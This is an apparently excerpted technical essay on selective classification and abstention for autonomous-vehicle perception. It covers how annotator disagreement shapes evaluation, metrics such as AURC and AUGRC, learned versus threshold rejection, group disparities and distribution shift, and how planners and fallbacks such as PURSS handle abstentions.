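Engineers could restrict the requirement to clear cases. In the example with 1,000 accepted images, this gives a selective risk of 1.03%, but that figure leaves out the 30 disputed images, and the car will still encounter scenes like them. The restriction can also remove much of the test data. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started from 716 cases that three dermatologists had reviewed. All three considered the photographs good enough to assess in only 318. Problems with the format of the published labels reduced the number to 78, and the dermatologists were less confident about those 78 than about the 240 that dropped out, so the filtering had left the harder diagnoses.

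A second option is to score against the whole distribution of human labels. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) recommends such metrics on the grounds that forcing one label per case biases the evaluation against models that report uncertainty. Selective risk then becomes the probability that a released label differs from a randomly chosen annotator's. This need not take more labels, because the usual calculation of how many inputs a test needs still applies if the tester draws one annotator at random for each image. Tao and colleagues found that, for calibration, one random judgement per image worked about as well as all 51.

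The drawback of this option is that even a perfect classifier has a minimum risk. Accepting the 30 evenly split images adds 15 expected errors, or 1.5%, whatever the classifier answers. An expert scores no better than a coin toss on such images. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes this effect more generally. The score also gives every annotator equal weight. If one annotator in ten notices a child behind a parked car and the other nine miss her, the answer "clear road" counts as 90% right.

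The strictest option is to require abstention on disputed images and count any label given to one as an error. The example classifier then has a selective risk of 4%. If it learned to reject exactly the 30 disputed images it had labeled, its risk would fall to 1.03%. Its coverage would fall from 80% to 77.6% if the 1,000 images it originally accepted came from a set of 1,250.

This rule needs a cut-off for "disputed", such as at least 20% dissent, and enough annotators to measure it. Three randomly chosen annotators would all agree on 52% of the images on which 20% of people would dissent, so those images would look undisputed. Testing a 0.1% limit takes 2,995 accepted images even if the classifier makes no errors, and collecting 51 judgements on each would bring the total to about 153,000. On the road there are no annotators, so the classifier would have to predict disagreement from the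 image alone, and its confidence may be a poor predictor of that disagreement.

For a car, scoring against a randomly chosen annotator is the most practical of the three. It is easy to test and already rewards abstention where people disagree, because rejecting an image on which annotators split evenly avoids a 50% chance of error. Engineers can add a separate abstention rule for a few situations they can describe in advance, such as a person standing half on the kerb.

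### Where the disagreement comes from

Czarnecki and Salay list an unclear concept, a poor view, a limited sensor and accidental labelling mistakes as possible causes of a split vote. Stutz and colleagues divide the causes into unreliable annotation and inherent uncertainty, and say it is hard to tell which of the two caused a given disagreement. Their inherent uncertainty covers images that contain too little information as well as classes that experts define differently, so it includes both the person in thick fog and the person at the kerb.

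The disagreement in CIFAR-10H comes mostly from poor image quality. Peterson and colleagues chose the images partly because they are only 32 by 32 pixels, which makes people disagree more. Words like "frog" and "truck" are not very vague, and a sharper photograph would settle many of the disputes. Tao and colleagues also tested a dataset in which people disagree about meaning. For each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, 100 people judged whether the second followed from the first. Temperature scaling on majority labels left a gap of 11% to 12% on this dataset, compared with just over 4% on CIFAR-10H. The networks and tasks also differed, so the larger gap does not establish that disagreement about meaning is harder for a network to learn. Tao and colleagues' results on skin images do not resolve this, because they generated the annotations artificially and gave every image of a condition the same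 pattern of disagreement.

Researchers can separate the causes of disagreement by collecting more than votes. Czarnecki and Salay suggest asking annotators for additional feedback. An annotator could report "I can't see well enough" or "I can see, but I don't know whether this counts". Showing the same image to the same person twice would expose careless answers. To tell whether the image or the wording of the labelling guide caused the disagreement, researchers could check whether a sharper image or a more precise guide brings the votes together.

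A classifier may abstain on the images people disagree about, but for a different reason. It might abstain on a photograph of a person at the kerb with one foot on the asphalt because its training data contained few kerbs. Retraining it with additional, undisputed photographs of people near kerbs would help to test this. If the classifier then became confident about the original photograph while annotators remained split, its earlier abstention would have come from a lack of examples.

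## What image-classification experiments show

Researchers who test abstention usually have only one label per image. They treat that label as correct and measure how well a classifier's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Risk–coverage curves

Researchers usually run a trained classifier on several thousand test images and sort the images by confidence. They accept only the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on up to all of them, and plot the selective risk at each coverage to get a risk–coverage curve. For one network that Mishra and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, selective risk was 22.1% at full coverage, 12.3% at 80% coverage and 4.2% at 50%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat, because rejecting images at random doesn't change the error rate among the rest.

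An engineer with a fixed coverage requirement needs only one point on the risk-coverage curve. Researchers who compare methods usually want a single number for the whole curve, and the most common choice is the area under it (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. Traub and colleagues showed in 2024 that AURC can rank a worse classifier above a better one. This happens even in a made-up example with three classifiers that each label ten images.

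| Classifier | Positions of the errors | Right–wrong pairs with the right answer ranked higher | Average selective risk (AURC) | Average errors per image seen (AUGRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10 | 50% | 30.3% | 11% |
| B | 5, 6 | 50% | 14.9% | 11% |
| C | 4, 5, 6 | 43% | 25.9% | 18% |

Classifier C makes more errors than A and ranks them less well, but it has a lower (better) AURC. A's most confident answer is wrong, so A's selective risk is 100% when it accepts only that image, and the error also counts in every larger accepted set. B makes as many errors as A and ranks them equally well overall, but its AURC is half as large.

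Traub and colleagues propose averaging the generalized risk instead, which is the number of accepted errors divided by all images. They call the result AUGRC. On a large test set it depends on only two quantities, the accuracy a at full coverage and the probability q that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-q)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

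AUGRC is the probability that, of two images drawn at random, the classifier misclassifies the first and is more confident about it than about the second. For a classifier that is 90% accurate, AUGRC is 5% if confidence is random, 1.4% if q is 90%, and 0.5% if the ranking is perfect. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking always lowers AUGRC.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which scores were in the top three on five of the six. Both rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the test images 500 times, so chance does not explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, a score based on repeated noisy runs of a network did better on AURC than the Deep Gamblers score, although the Deep Gamblers network was more accurate and ranked its errors better. A few very confident errors, out of 446, dominated the Deep Gamblers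 network's AURC. The images it got wrong with such confidence were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC can give the most weight to the images with the least reliable labels.

AUGRC is a tool for comparing methods. It averages over coverages that would be impractical in a car, such as 10%, so the classifier with the best AUGRC may not be the best at the coverage a specification requires. Traub and colleagues use selective risk to judge a system at a chosen threshold, and suggest a partial AUGRC when only some coverages matter.

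### Training a network to reject versus using a threshold

SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, two methods that train a network to abstain, outperformed ordinary networks in early tests. Leo Feng and colleagues (2023) examined whether the learned rejection rules explained the improvement. They trained networks with these methods, then replaced the learned rule with a threshold on the network's highest class score. This improved the results further, and Feng and colleagues concluded that the training had produced a better classifier rather than a better way of rejecting.

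Mishra and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 and added their own method, SYNC, which trains the rejection rule to follow the top score. The table gives the selective risk at 50% coverage on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training method | Learned rejection rule | Threshold on the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SelectiveNet | 10.4% | 4.2% |
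| CIFAR-100 | Deep Gamblers | 13.5% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SYNC | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | SelectiveNet | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Deep Gamblers | 18.9% | 6.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | SYNC | 3.3% | 5.6% |

The threshold does better than the learned rule in five of the six rows. On ImageNet-100, Deep Gamblers misclassified 20.8% of images at full coverage and 18.9% of the half it accepted, so its learned rule was only slightly better than rejecting images at random. The exception is SYNC on ImageNet-100, whose learned rule beat the threshold on all three networks at every coverage from 30% to 90%, although SelectiveNet with a threshold was better at 10% and 20%. A learned rule can therefore improve on the threshold, at least when training ties the rule to the network's confidence.

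The evidence that the classifiers themselves improved is weaker. At full coverage, an ordinary network misclassified 21.8% of the ImageNet-100 images, compared with 21.1% for SelectiveNet, 20.8% for Deep Gamblers and 20.2% for SYNC. This fits the explanation by Feng and colleagues, but the differences are small. Mishra and colleagues do not report the ordinary network's risk at lower coverages, which is needed to work out how much of the improvement a better classifier explains.

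*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner test, using language models that answer factual questions. It compares two ways to make a model abstain. The first is to train the model with a reward for correct answers, a penalty for wrong ones and nothing for "I don't know". The second is to leave the model unchanged and withhold its least confident answers. A trained model has only one coverage, so Zhang and colleagues set the confidence threshold on the original model to match it. They then split the difference in risk into the errors that training corrected and the errors that abstention caught.

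Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and must abstain on 300. If 84% of the withheld answers were wrong, abstention removes 252 errors and leaves 148 among the 700 released answers, an error rate of 21%. If training also corrects 35 more of the released answers than it makes wrong, 113 errors remain, and the rate falls to 16%.

Across three models and three sets of questions, the original model had got 84.3% of the questions on which the trained models abstained wrong. The figure was only 59.5% for abstentions based on a simple confidence score, the probability of the answer, and 84.6% for those based on whether several sampled answers agreed in meaning. The trained models still had lower risk because they had learned to answer better in all nine settings, which lowered risk by about 5 percentage points on average.

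Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly and added a threshold afterwards. At matched coverage, the mean risk was 1.5 points lower than that of the strongest of three methods that train abstention directly, and the threshold did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The margin is modest, but the threshold also lets the designer change the coverage later. Retraining the strongest of those methods with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage. Factual questions differ from camera images in many ways, so this result supports the finding by Feng and colleagues only by analogy.

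### How far a classifier is from an ideal ranking

A threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as the classifier ranks them. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real classifiers with an ideal one that has the same accuracy but ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. If the accuracy is 80%, the ideal classifier makes no errors at any coverage up to 80%. At 90% coverage it has to accept some wrong answers, and its selective accuracy is 80/90, or 88.9%. The gap between the two classifiers is the ideal one's selective accuracy minus the real one's at the same coverage.

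Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

- The image may not determine the label, so that even the best classifier would sometimes be wrong.
- The network may be too simple to represent the best classifier.
- The confidence score may rank wrong answers above right ones.
- The test set is finite, so the measured gap varies by chance.
- Training may have stopped short of the best network, or conditions may have changed since.

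They also state that the gap is at most the sum of one term for each source, but the published inequality fails in a simple case. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" on every frame, and "yes" has a 30% chance of being right. At 30% coverage, the ideal ranking would accept only right answers, while the real classifier is right on 30% of the frames it accepts, so the gap is 70 percentage points. The first term contributes 30 points, because even the best answer, "no", would be wrong 30% of the time. The term for an overly simple network should contribute the other 40, but the published formula makes it zero whenever the classifier answers "yes". Defining this term as the accuracy lost compared with the best classifier repairs the inequality. However, the first two terms then add up to the selective risk, which the gap can never exceed anyway, so the list is more useful for identifying possible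 sources of the gap than for limiting its size.

Rabanser and Papernot tested three networks of increasing size on CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of different car models. The larger networks came closer to the ideal curve. On versions of the CIFAR datasets with several human labels per image, the networks did worst on the images the labelers disagreed about most.

Recalibration does little to close the gap, because at a fixed coverage it can help only if it changes the order of the images. An adjustment that keeps the order does not change the term for an overly simple network, because Rabanser and Papernot define that term so that it depends only on the labels and on which images the classifier accepts. They nevertheless write that such an adjustment reduces the term.

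Dividing the raw scores by a temperature T can change how images rank by confidence when there are at least three labels. In an example by Rabanser and Papernot, one image has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. With T = 1, the network is more confident about the first image, at 58% against 51%. With T = 3, it is more confident about the second, at 43% against 41%. Two images change places at one exact value of T and stay swapped beyond it, so Rabanser and Papernot cannot conclude from the single crossing point, as they do, that swaps are very rare. The CIFAR-100 experiment is better evidence that they are rare, because temperature scaling made the confidence more accurate and left the gap almost unchanged.

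Some recalibration methods can make selective classification worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every image in a range of scores the same confidence, so the choice of which of those images to reject becomes random.

Recalibration helps set a threshold by Chow's rule, but lowering a given classifier's selective risk at a fixed coverage requires a better ranking of its predictions by confidence.

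Ensembles, which are groups of networks trained separately on the same task, improved the ranking most reliably in these tests. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes one common score, the average of the networks' top scores. Two networks that start from different random settings tend to make different mistakes, so an image on which only one of them is confident drops down the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot found that ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most. Running five networks takes about five times as much computation per frame, which matters in a car.

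Franc and colleagues proposed getting better scores from a second model that predicts the first one's errors. Such a model can also show whether a ranking has room to improve. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network to predict errors from the first network's internal features. If it does so better than the first network's own confidence, the features contain information that the confidence leaves out. The second network gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it gained a lot with ordinary networks but almost nothing with ensembles. If the labelled data included enough lamp posts, this test could reveal the problem with the classifier that is confident about them before anyone identified lamp posts as the cause.

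### Groups for which abstention makes accuracy worse

Abstention can widen the difference in accuracy between groups even while overall accuracy improves, as Jones and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020).

They explain this using the margin, which is the classifier's confidence with a plus sign when the answer is right and a minus sign when it is wrong. A threshold removes answers with margins close to zero, whether right or wrong. A group's accuracy rises if this removes a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, and falls if it does the opposite.

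Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups. The average margin is 1.5 in the majority group, which makes up 95% of the images, and −0.2 in the minority group. The classifier then starts abstaining when the margin is between −1 and 1.

| | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy on accepted images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 93.3% | 99.1% | 70% |
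| Minority | 42.1% | 35.2% | 33% |
| Everyone | 90.7% | 97.6% | 68% |

The classifier is wrong more often than right on the minority group, and its most confident answers there are the least accurate. The group makes up 5% of the images but 64% of the accepted errors, and its coverage is less than half the majority's. A tester who looked only at the bottom row would miss these problems and approve the change.

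The effect depends on the group's initial accuracy. If the minority's average margin were 0.3, its accuracy would rise from 62% to 71%, and the difference between the groups would shrink slightly. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) likewise notes that accuracy at full coverage is a strong indicator of the size of the disparity.

A network can be confidently wrong about a group when it has learned a cue that usually accompanies the label but doesn't define it. For example, if nearly all the pedestrians in the training images are upright, a network that relies on upright posture may classify the road as clear with high confidence when someone in a wheelchair is crossing. A stricter confidence threshold would not make it abstain.

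Jones and colleagues tested group distributionally robust optimization as a remedy. This method is applied before anyone adds a threshold, and it trains the classifier to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. They found that abstention can work well on networks that are equally accurate for all groups at full coverage. The training method requires someone to define the groups and label them in the training data. Jones and colleagues left open how to train with less of this information and how to weigh the burden of abstention itself when one group gets fewer answers.

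Later work changes the training loss or the rejection rule. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) cites a training loss by Lee and colleagues that accounts for performance on each subgroup. The paper's own method, IFAC, rejects answers that appear unfair as well as uncertain ones. It searches the classifier's past decisions for patterns such as predicting a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but for only 40% of other people with one. When a new case fits such a pattern, IFAC compares the decision with the outcomes of similar people in other groups. If the decision still looks unfair, IFAC rejects it when the classifier's confidence is high and reverses it when the confidence is low.

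Lenders and colleagues report smaller differences in error rates between groups on the accepted cases. Their method suits decisions about people whose attributes are already recorded in a table. Camera images don't come with those attributes, and changing an uncertain "yes" about a pedestrian to "no" would be dangerous. For perception, it is safer to improve the classifier on the group where it performs badly and to certify its performance on that group separately.

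### Fog, new hospitals and new classes

A reject option is most valuable if it withholds more labels when conditions get worse. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of frames in clear weather and 80% in fog. If it still accepts 90% of frames in fog, its selective risk is at least 11%, even with a perfect confidence ranking, because the 10% it rejects can include at most half of the wrong answers. To keep the risk low, its confidence must fall enough in fog to reduce coverage.

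Rabanser and Papernot tested how the gap changes on two datasets. CIFAR-10C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including fog, motion blur and sensor noise, at five levels of severity. Camelyon17 contains tissue images for cancer detection, with test images from a different hospital than the training images. The gap widened as the damage became more severe, and it was also larger at the new hospital. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that the networks become "over-confidently wrong" and that abstention no longer picks out the easy images.

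The direction of this result is plausible, and Rabanser and Papernot point to a 2019 study in which many measures of uncertainty also got worse under changed conditions. But the gap is an imperfect measure of ranking because it also grows when accuracy falls. At 50% coverage, a classifier that ranks images at random has a gap of 5 points if it is 95% accurate and 30 points if it is 70% accurate, although its ranking is equally useless. Traub and colleagues make the same criticism of the area between the ideal and real curves, which many papers use as a pure measure of ranking. The probability q that a right answer outranks a wrong one would separate the effect of ranking from that of accuracy.

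A car in fog also differs from these tests because it uses a threshold that engineers chose earlier. A risk–coverage curve compares images within one test set, so it shows the risk at each coverage as if the threshold had been adjusted for the new conditions. To find out whether confidence falls when accuracy does, a tester has to keep the original threshold and report coverage and selective risk before and after the conditions change. The reject option is working if coverage falls sharply while risk stays low, but if risk rises and coverage barely changes, the classifier is failing to abstain on many of the images it gets wrong.

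Images from new classes are harder still, because none of the classifier's labels is correct for them, so every one it accepts is an error. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* argues that researchers should count these errors together with errors on familiar classes. For example, a classifier tested only on familiar classes might accept 900 images with 9 errors, a selective risk of 1%. If it also accepts 30 images from new classes, the combined risk is 39 in 930, or 4.2%.

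*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* also criticises the top score for depending on the scale of the raw scores, and proposes confidence scores computed directly from the raw scores. In the example with T = 1 and T = 3, dividing all the raw scores by 3 reversed the order of the two images, although it added no information about either. Ranking the images by the difference between their two highest raw scores would have kept the order, because that difference was ten times larger for the first image at both temperatures. A stable ranking can still be wrong, because a network can produce a large difference for an image of something absent from its training data.

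Rabanser and Papernot use synthetic data and conventional image networks in their main experiments and leave a full study of large pretrained models to future work. Their results on fog and new hospitals may therefore not hold for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Such a model may have been trained on far more foggy images, which could make it more accurate without making its confidence more useful for identifying the remaining errors.

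### From test images to a drive

Benchmarks are useful for comparing two rejection methods on the same images. Since the labels and difficulty are the same for both, any difference in results comes from the methods or from chance, and resampling the images can estimate the effect of chance. The selective risk measured on a benchmark carries over less well to other datasets, because it depends on how many hard images the benchmark contains.

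Coverage is also less certain on the road than on a risk-coverage curve, where researchers can choose a threshold that accepts exactly 80% of the test images. If engineers set the threshold to accept 80% of a separate sample of 1,000 images, coverage on new images from the same source typically differs from 80% by about 1.3 percentage points. In fog, it could differ by much more.

Benchmark scores also don't reflect the order in which images arrive, which matters for abstentions as it does for errors. If a car's camera delivers 600 frames a minute and its classifier accepts 90% of them, the classifier abstains on 60 frames a minute. If these are scattered, the planner can usually rely on a label from a tenth of a second earlier. If they all come in a row, the car travels 83 metres at 50 km/h without a label. Both cases have the same coverage and can have the same selective risk, AURC and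 AUGRC.

In a test set, the classifier's output does not affect the next image. On the road, if a car brakes after an abstention, its camera views a person at the kerb for longer and from further away, which may be enough for the classifier to assign a label. Braking may also surprise the driver behind. Estimating the risk of a whole drive therefore requires a model of what the car does after each label and each abstention, and of how other people respond.

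## What an abstention requires of the planner and the fallback

A limit on selective risk applies only to frames on which the classifier outputs a label. The car still has to drive when the classifier abstains, so its specification needs a second clause for those frames. Without one, engineers could meet the limit by passing every hard case to a fallback that handles it worse than the classifier would have.

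### The risk of abstaining

Let c be the coverage, measured by encounter, such as one approach to a person near the road. Let h_a be the chance of harm in an encounter where perception releases a label, and h_f the chance of harm when it abstains and the fallback takes over. The total risk per encounter is

$$H = c\,h_a + (1-c)\,h_f.$$

Suppose coverage is 95%, accepted encounters lead to harm 1 time in 10,000, and rejected encounters, which go to the fallback, lead to harm 1 time in 100. The overall rate of harm is 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 10⁻², or 5.95 per 10,000 encounters. Suppose the same classifier would cause harm 3 times in 10,000 if it had to answer every time. The reject option then cuts the risk on accepted encounters to a third of that rate, but nearly doubles the overall risk.

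Without abstention, the risk of harm is 3 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. Encounters that the classifier would accept contribute 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ of this. The 5% that it would reject contribute the other 2.05 × 10⁻⁴, so releasing labels there leads to harm in 0.41% of them. Abstaining lowers the total risk only if the fallback leads to harm in less than 0.41% of the rejected encounters. This is Chow's rule with the fallback's risk as the penalty for rejection.

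The second clause can therefore be a limit on H. If H must be no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴, the rejected encounters can contribute up to 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, so the fallback must lead to harm in no more than 0.21% of the encounters it handles. Engineers can't measure the fallback's rate of harm on a set of test images, because it depends on the brakes, the road and the traffic behind.

### What the planner can do

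| Response | What the planner needs to know | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | That the cause is likely to pass | A tenth of a second to a few seconds |
| Use another sensor | That the other sensor doesn't have the same problem | Very little if the sensor is already running |
| Act on a coarser category | That every label left open belongs to it | None |
| Restrict actions, for example by slowing down | Limits on where things are and how fast they can move | A few seconds to take full effect |
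| Hand over to a person | That someone is able and ready to drive | Ten seconds or more |
| Stop | That there is room ahead and no danger from behind | 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² |

Distance determines which responses are still possible. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 60 metres from the person at the kerb when its classifier abstains. With half a second to react and braking at 4 m/s², it needs 31 metres to stop, so it can keep its speed and look again for about two seconds before it has to brake. At 35 metres, it has only 0.3 seconds. If it had already slowed to 30 km/h at that distance, it would need 13 metres to stop and could look again for more than two and a half seconds.

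Another sensor helps only if it fails for different reasons. Radar can measure distances through fog that blocks a camera's view, but it can't settle whether a pedestrian with one foot on the asphalt counts as on the roadway.

Slowing down early has little downside and is easy to reverse. *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* adds a "cautious state" between normal driving and the fallback. When an outside source reports a possible hazard, the car slows within comfortable limits and takes stronger action only if its own sensors confirm the hazard. In simulations of an automated lane-keeping system, the early warning gave the car more time to react and made braking more comfortable, even when the outside information was unreliable. An abstention could trigger the same cautious state.

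Combining responses can make abstention worthwhile. In the earlier example, suppose that slowing down and looking again resolves nine in ten abstentions, and that harm occurs in 0.1% of those encounters. In the remaining tenth the car stops, and harm occurs in 1% of those stops. The average risk of the fallback is then 0.19%, and the total risk is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, below the 3 × 10⁻⁴ without abstention.

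A planner that works with probabilities needs them even when perception abstains. In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026), the planner ignores the perception output when uncertainty is high and treats every possible value as equally likely. These probabilities depend on how the designer divides up the possibilities. For the same image, the probability of a clear road is one-half if the values are "pedestrian" and "clear", but one-third if the designer adds "cyclist".

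Researchers have studied how to measure uncertainty more than which responses to it work. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* that researchers usually judge uncertainty estimates by perception measures, such as false detections and calibration errors, and not by whether the estimates help an agent choose what to do.

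### Acting only on what is safe in every credible state

A planner can look for an action that is safe under every possibility, without assigning a probability to each. *PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a procedure by extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. The RSS rules determine which actions are safe in a given situation, for example how large a gap to keep behind another car. If everyone follows them, nobody collides, but the rules assume perfect perception. PURSS removes that assumption in four steps.

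1. The engineers choose a confidence level β, such as 95%.
2. Perception reports a set of credible states that contains the true state with probability β. It replaces an uncertain class with a broader one, and an uncertain speed or distance with an interval.
3. The RSS rules determine which actions are safe in each credible state.
4. The planner chooses among the actions that are safe in all of them.

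The chosen action is then safe in the true state with probability at least β, provided that the perception system's uncertainty estimates are correct. The procedure has the same form as supervaluation, as does the earlier check of sentences against a prediction set.

In an example from Salay and colleagues, the vehicle ahead is travelling at an estimated 30 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The credible speeds are 29 to 31 m/s at 68% confidence and 28 to 32 m/s at 95%. The slowest credible speed determines the gap, because a slower vehicle stops in a shorter distance. The table shows the gap for a car that also travels at 30 m/s, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², if the vehicle ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s². For simplicity, it leaves out the acceleration that RSS allows for during the reaction time.

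| What perception reports | Slowest credible speed | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle at exactly 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 34 m |
| A vehicle, speed at 68% confidence | 29 m/s | 37 m |
| A vehicle, speed at 95% confidence | 28 m/s | 41 m |
| A vehicle, speed with a 10⁻⁹ chance of error | about 24 m/s | 54 m |
| A vehicle or a static object | 0 m/s | 90 m |

The fourth row assumes that the errors follow a bell curve even at a one-in-a-billion extreme, which is hard to check. The last row shows that when perception abstains on the type of object, the car needs 90 metres instead of 34, so it has to drop back. If the car is only 40 metres behind when perception abstains and the object turns out to be static, it can't stop in time.

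Widening each value into its own range can make the car drive more cautiously than the evidence requires. Suppose the object is either a parked car 70 metres ahead or a moving car 40 metres ahead. The separate ranges for speed and distance also include a parked car 40 metres ahead, which is worse than either possibility and which perception has ruled out. Reporting the two states as a list avoids this, but a list can become very long when there are many objects.

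### Two questions about the lane

Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* uses PURSS to derive requirements for perception. In the example, a lane is either clear or obstructed, and an obstruction is either a vehicle ahead or a static object. The car can continue, follow or stop. If the car has enough distance to stop, the safe actions might be as follows.

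| What perception reports | States left open | Actions safe in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | Clear lane | Continue, stop |
| "Vehicle" | Vehicle | Follow, stop |
| "Static object" | Static object | Stop |
| "Obstructed" | Vehicle or static object | Stop |
| No answer | All three | Stop |

Czarnecki sets different requirements for the two questions. Perception must answer "obstructed or clear?" correctly, and measure the distance to within 5 cm, 100% of the time in the conditions the car is designed for, with a permitted error rate of 10⁻⁹. It needs to answer "vehicle or static object?" only 90% of the time, with a permitted error rate of 10⁻⁴, and measure distance to within 25 cm and speed to within 0.5 m/s.

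The coarse question requires full coverage, so perception may never abstain on it. The fine question requires 90% coverage, so perception may abstain up to 10% of the time. When it abstains, it still reports "obstructed", and the car prepares to stop.

The coarse question needs an answer 100% of the time, even though stopping is safe in all three states in the table. A car that stopped whenever perception gave no answer would often brake in an empty lane, delaying its passengers and endangering the traffic behind. Without the distance, the planner also can't tell whether it still has room to stop.

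The coarse question is also easier to answer. Radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) can detect that something is ahead without identifying it. Czarnecki notes that some kinds of information take longer to become certain than others, so a car's perception system might confirm within a few frames that the lane is obstructed and only later that the obstruction is a moving lorry.

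These requirements are not yet testable, because Czarnecki gives no unit for the error rates, which could be per frame or per hour, and sets no limit on how long perception may go without answering the fine question.

As the earlier calculation showed, testing the 10⁻⁹ level directly is impractical. Three independent sensors that each miss one obstruction in 1,000 would together miss one in a billion, but heavy snow can impair all three at once. In the same talk, which predates the publication of PURSS, Czarnecki concluded that engineers could not yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires, but saw a use for it in reducing risk further ahead, where there is time to correct a mistake.

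### Categories based on what the car must do

In Czarnecki's framework, a misperception is irrelevant to safety if the same actions are safe in the true and perceived states. A car that mistakes a roadside tree trunk for a pole, for example, should act the same way in either case. A mistake is dangerous only if it makes an unsafe action look safe. Taking a static object for a moving vehicle is dangerous because the planner may then follow it, while the opposite mistake only makes the car stop unnecessarily. Distance also matters, since a pedestrian and a post may allow the same actions at 200 metres but rule them out at 20 metres.

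This suggests choosing labels by how the car has to respond to each object. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, did this for the German road traffic regulations. They listed what a car must do about each kind of object and merged the kinds that require the same behaviour. For example, a car may have to yield to other road users but not to wild animals, so a classifier has to tell them apart. This produced 39 legal categories, while the driving dataset with the most object-detection classes in their survey had 23. They then split some of the legal categories where collisions would differ in severity or likelihood, for instance to separate pedestrians and cyclists from people protected by a car body.

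Mori and colleagues also found a problem for planners that replace an uncertain label with a coarser category. A cautious substitute must never lead the car to break a rule. Only four legal categories were candidates, and the researchers ruled out two of them because mistaking a motorway or a built-up area gives a badly wrong speed limit. They conclude that most errors between legal categories directly break a rule.

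Abstention is less damaging than misclassification. A car that mistakes one category for another follows the wrong rule, but a car that leaves both open can follow the rules for both, as long as they don't conflict. If it can't tell whether a figure is a child or a dog, it can slow down as it would for an unpredictable animal and yield as it would for a child. If it can't tell whether it is on a motorway or a town street, it can't follow both rules, because driving at 50 km/h is dangerous on the first and 130 km/h on the second.

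A duty can also be worded so that the planner doesn't have to decide whether a person at the kerb is "on the roadway". At pedestrian crossings, German law requires drivers to give way to anyone who evidently wants to cross, whether they have one foot on the asphalt or are still waiting to step off the kerb. However, "evidently wants to cross" has its own borderline cases, such as a person looking for the bus. Wording duties this way can reduce a specification's dependence on vague words, but it can't always eliminate it.

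### Whether the car would keep stopping

A car that acts only when an action is safe in every open state might hardly move. If there are ten objects in view and perception abstains on each of them 5% of the time, independently, at least one object is open about 40% of the time. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that greater caution may slow the car's progress and leave the trade-off to future work. RSS is cautious even with perfect perception. Czarnecki says it drives more conservatively than people do, for example when negotiating a merge.

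Defenders of the approach can reply that most abstentions rule out no useful actions. If only one of the ten objects is close enough for its category to affect which actions are safe, the 40% falls to 5%. Even for that object, "pedestrian or cyclist" may be all the planner needs to know. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* similarly assesses a perception failure by the risk it poses to the car's driving, so that the car can be risk-averse without avoiding all risk.

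Bounds on what is uncertain also help the planner. If an abstention left the position and speed of the person at the kerb unbounded, the car could only stop. Suppose instead that perception locates the person to within half a metre and that the person moves at no more than 3 m/s. After one second, the person can be at most 3.5 metres closer to the car's path than the estimated position. If the car will be past within that second and its path is more than 3.5 metres from the estimated position, it can keep going, even if perception never determines whether the person is on the roadway.

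Some planners change an action's parameters when no existing action fits. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) starts from rules written for perfect perception and then accounts for uncertainty. One of its methods keeps the actions the rules allow in every possible state, as PURSS does. Another calculates new parameters that are safe when the controller can't determine which action to take. For example, a car that can't determine whether to follow at 50 km/h or stop might follow at 20 km/h with a much larger gap.

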